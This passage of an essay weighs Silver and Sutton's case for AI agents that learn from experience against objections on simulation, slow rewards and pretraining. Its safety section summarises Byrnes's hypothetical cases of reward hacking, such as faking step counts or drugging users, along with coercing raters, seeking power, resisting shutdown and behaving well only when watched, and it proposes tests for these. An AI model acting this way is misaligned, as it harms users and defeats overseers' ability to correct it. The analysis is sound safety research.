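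Sonya Huang, one of the two Sequoia partners backing Silver's "world built to teach it", countered that developers can generate unlimited synthetic worlds and that several new self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers keep finding where the simulator differs from reality and correcting it. He wants the agent to do that work by learning a simulator from its own experience and updating it whenever it is wrong.

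Evidence from earlier systems supports part of Javed's argument. The engineers behind the racing drone Swift needed real flights to correct its simulator, and more simulated data can't remove the errors in density functional theory's predictions for real materials. But Javed's claim that people must choose the data is too strong. Cowsik and colleagues' generator learned which programs were worth writing without human judgment, although its learner picked up general patterns and few facts about the world.

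Sutton also says that the field has essentially no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, but MuZero, which Silver helped to build, did this in Go, chess and Atari games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend. An example of such an abstraction is "take a flight to another city", which covers thousands of small actions.

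*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the rival platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable networks trained on different data converge on the same representation of reality. If the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated tasks should cope with the real world without further learning. However, according to the thesis, most real problems are currently too big to simulate fully. More computing power may not change this, because it also lets agents sense the world in more detail, which gives them more to model.

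### Slow rewards and borrowed knowledge

Rewards from the open world arrive slowly. AlphaZero got the results of 44 million chess games in nine hours. A tutoring agent with a million students, each taking one exam a year, would need 44 years to collect as many results. The exam results would also be a less reliable measure of the agent's performance, because they depend on the students' schools, health and families.

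An agent could learn faster by practising inside its own model of the world, as DreamerV3 does, but that model would have to represent people accurately. It could also learn from quicker signals, such as a daily step count in place of a yearly health check. But these tend to measure what the user wants less accurately, which makes them easier to exploit.

A further objection is that the biggest recent advances combined human text with reinforcement learning. In May 2026 Gemini, using Lean's error messages, solved Erdős problems that AlphaProof's search alone couldn't. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later, almost certainly from models first trained on human text. When Silver left DeepMind, The Decoder reported that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, thought language models could still improve considerably.

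Silver and Sutton's 2025 argument holds up fairly well against these results, because they allowed for human data at the start and predicted only that experience would come to dominate. The results are much stronger evidence against the plan to do without pretraining. They also count against Sutton's June 2026 claim, described in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries. Sutton could answer that Lean did the evaluating, and he does treat mathematics as a special case because its rules are known. But that answer would limit his claim to domains without a checker, where his own approach has also achieved little so far.

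### Are the rewards safe?

Silver and Sutton accept that their proposal increases some risks. An agent that acts by itself for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and it may be harder to interpret if it doesn't reason as people do. They also claim three safety benefits. The agent could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People's feedback could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. Physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

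The same time limit slows the agent's learning, so it weakens the promise of rapid discovery as much as it supports the claim of safety. It also does little to slow progress in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the results.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the other two benefits in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He asks what a very capable agent would do to maximise the proposed rewards. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent could drug the user. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish score could bribe the examiner, or gather money and power around the world in case they helped. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

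In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent whose overall goal is human well-being would respond to signs of distress and change course, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the agent could then raise its reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by altering them so that they show less distress. He also thinks adjustable weights don't help, because if every setting of w₁, w₂ and w₃ leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing among them can't make it safe.

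An agent that learns throughout its life could change its values after it becomes strong, even if they formed early, while it was too weak to coerce anyone without being punished for it. Forming values early might work for a system that stops learning, but continual learning is central to the proposal.

Byrnes also argues that success with weak agents proves little about stronger ones. Now, developers who see an agent exploiting its reward can switch it off and fix the problem, as OpenAI's researchers did in hide-and-seek. That stops working once an agent can foresee the fix and plan around it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he expects such failures to get worse because developers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. Silver and Sutton's reward could be a neural network that takes in what the user says, which partly answers this objection. Byrnes thinks a learned reward changes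 the form of the exploits without removing them. He thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found one.

His examples assume an agent far more capable than any system trained from scratch so far, and nobody has tested what such an agent would do. But his argument applies if Silver's and Sutton's plans succeed, so the weakness of current agents does not refute it.

### Dropping the data but not the knowledge

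In his essay, Byrnes also gives an argument against removing human data. He thinks a language model that behaves kindly does so largely because it learned to copy human behaviour during pretraining, and that an agent trained only by reinforcement learning would lack this starting point. The agent would learn to be kind where kindness earned reward and would have no reason to be kind elsewhere.

Open-world agents can learn about people from experience, so they don't offer the protection Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for, which was that a system without human data would know too little about people to manipulate them. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes people. Their health assistant predicts its conversations with the user, and their main safety proposal requires an agent to recognise human distress. Sutton says synthetic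 data is inadequate partly because other people's minds matter to an agent. Javed expects agents to learn about human culture as part of their experience.

Such an agent would have a detailed model of humans without ever having trained on a human-written dataset. It would lack whatever decent habits pretraining provides but would still learn enough to deceive people, which could be the worst combination for safety. AlphaZero and Minimo, the prover that started from axioms, are different because neither their inputs nor their rewards depend on what a person thinks. Their ignorance of people comes as much from the closed domain as from the lack of human data.

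Ineffable's approach might preserve some of that ignorance for a while if the world the company builds has no people in it. Huang and Lin suggest that a superlearner could rediscover language, but agents that invented a language among themselves would probably develop their own conventions, like the players in the lever game, and would need contact with people to learn a human one. If the company wants a system that people can talk to, the system will have to learn about them at some point.

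### Results that would test the thesis

| Test | Would support the thesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Give one copy of an agent a year of continued learning in use and freeze the other | The learning copy pulls ahead and keeps its old skills | It forgets, or the frozen copy does as well when given notes on what has changed |
| Compare an agent trained from scratch with a pretrained one, using equal computation, on a task with no exact checker | The agent trained from scratch wins, or catches up as computation grows | The pretrained agent keeps its lead at every scale |
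| Move an agent from a built world to a real one | It adapts from its own experience | Engineers have to keep correcting the simulator |
| Give an agent a chance to tamper with its reward or pressure the person who rates it | It leaves both alone, even when tampering would pay and nobody would notice | It takes the chance, or stops only when people are watching |

The comparison with a frozen copy is the easiest to run, since it works with small agents and doesn't depend on either company reaching its larger goals. The tampering test is more urgent for safety but harder to interpret, because a capable agent that suspected a test might behave well for that reason alone.
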